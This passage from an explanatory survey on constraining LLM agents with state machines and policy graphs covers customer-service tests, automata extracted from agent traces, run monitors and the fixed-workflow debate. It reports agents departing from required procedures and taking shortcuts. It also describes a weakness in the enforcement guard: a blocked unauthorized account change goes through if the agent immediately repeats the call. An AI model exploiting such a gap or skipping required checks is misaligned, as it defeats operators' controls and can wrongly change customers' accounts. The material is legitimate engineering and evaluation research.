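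Putting the graph into the agent's prompt, without the second model call and the stored position, did not help with tasks that required changing the customer's account. On a smaller set of shop tasks, the overall success rate fell from 57.5 to 35 percent. This agrees with the earlier finding that agents often depart from plans they hold only as text.

In the airline tests, some customers made false claims to obtain changes they had no right to. They succeeded in 20 percent of attempts without the graph and 8.7 percent with it. The graph helps because eligibility counts only when a tool result confirms it. The protection is weaker than in the refund machine because the program blocks an unauthorized change only once after each customer message, and the change goes through if the agent immediately repeats the call. The extra model calls cost about $0.40 per conversation.

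### State machines recovered from recorded runs

Agents in a free loop also follow patterns, and a program can extract these as a state machine. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, did this for twelve public collections of agent runs, including programming, web browsing and customer service. Their method has four steps:

1. Reduce every message in a run to a short label, such as the name of the tool the agent called.
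2. Combine all the runs into a tree in which runs with the same beginning share a branch.
3. Merge all nodes that follow the same label into one state.
4. Remove transitions that occurred only once, unless a state has no other way out.

For example, a run with the labels "search, edit, search, execute" produces a loop between "search" and "edit".

The resulting machines have only 7 to 43 states. The method always produces one state per label plus an initial state, so a machine's small size shows that the agent had few kinds of action, not that it behaved regularly.

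The order of the actions is better evidence. On new runs from the same collections, the machines could follow at least 99.7 percent of the steps on average. When Cho and colleagues shuffled the steps of real runs in eight collections, the machines rejected at least 99.9 percent of the shuffled runs. Knowing the current state also makes the next step easier to predict. Averaged over five collections, the uncertainty fell from 2.44 to 0.93 bits per step, which is roughly the difference between guessing among five equally likely actions and guessing between two.

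The pattern seems to depend more on the agent's tools and instructions than on its language model. In customer service tasks, state machines built separately for four different models had nearly the same states and shared 80 to 92 percent of their transitions. A single machine built from all four models' runs could also follow every run, though this is weak evidence by itself because it was built from those same runs.

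The share of a run that the machine could follow barely predicted whether the run succeeded, because failed runs also consist mostly of familiar steps. More detailed measures, such as how often a run visits each state and how unusual its transitions are, did predict failure. For the telephone company's tasks, a failed run received a higher risk score than a successful one 94 percent of the time.

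Using such measures to stop bad runs early is harder. On one set of programming tasks, a simple monitor flagged runs about a third of the way through, with an F1 score of 0.904. Flagging every run would have scored 0.914, because 84 percent of the runs failed.

A state machine extracted from an agent's runs is a risky template for a new agent, because it includes any shortcuts the first agent took as normal transitions. In the tests by Kang and colleagues, only 17.5 percent of the telephone company runs without a graph both reached the right result and followed the required procedure.

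### Whether fixed workflows still pay

Developers disagree about whether such structures are worth building as models improve. *Harness as a Language* (2026) describes a trend towards simpler agent programs. Many early frameworks helped developers hard-code a graph of steps, while newer ones run the model in a loop with tools and let it choose the order of steps. The paper argues that a hand-designed workflow contains assumptions about its environment and becomes rigid where they don't hold. In the puzzle experiment with a hidden rule change, for example, the fixed state machine did worse than no state machine.

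Other work still recommends fixed steps for familiar tasks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers to start with a fixed workflow and switch to an agent that chooses its own steps only when the task requires it. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026), on assigning customs codes to goods, argues that when the stages are known in advance, fixing them gives more consistent results, easier debugging and tighter cost control. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) cites Agentless, an earlier system that used three fixed stages and repaired software more effectively than agents that planned their own steps.

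*ActionEngine* (2026) stores a website as a state machine and has a language model write one program for the whole task, which then runs mostly without further model calls. It completed 91.2 percent of its web tasks, compared with 82.7 percent for the coding agent Claude Code, and used 14 to 22 times fewer input tokens. The state machine describes the website, and the model still plans each task, so the result supports running a finished plan over deciding at every click. It does not show that workflows designed by hand are better.

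The benefit can shrink or grow as models improve. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, StateFlow's advantage over ReAct fell from 13 to 9 points on database questions but rose from 3.5 to 7.5 on command-line tasks. In the airline tests, the strongest agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gained least from the policy graph, and a simpler guard that checked only proposed account changes also brought it to 78 percent. All these models have stronger successors, which may need even less guidance on short tasks.

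A rule that has to hold in every conversation still needs a program to enforce it, even if the model improves. If the refund agent's model became very reliable, the company could merge "Identify", "Check" and "Confirm" into one state and let the model ask its questions in any order. The machine would then have three states, "Talk", "Pay" and "Close". The program in front of the refund tool would still require a click on the "agree" button and a matching order less than 30 days old with no earlier refund.
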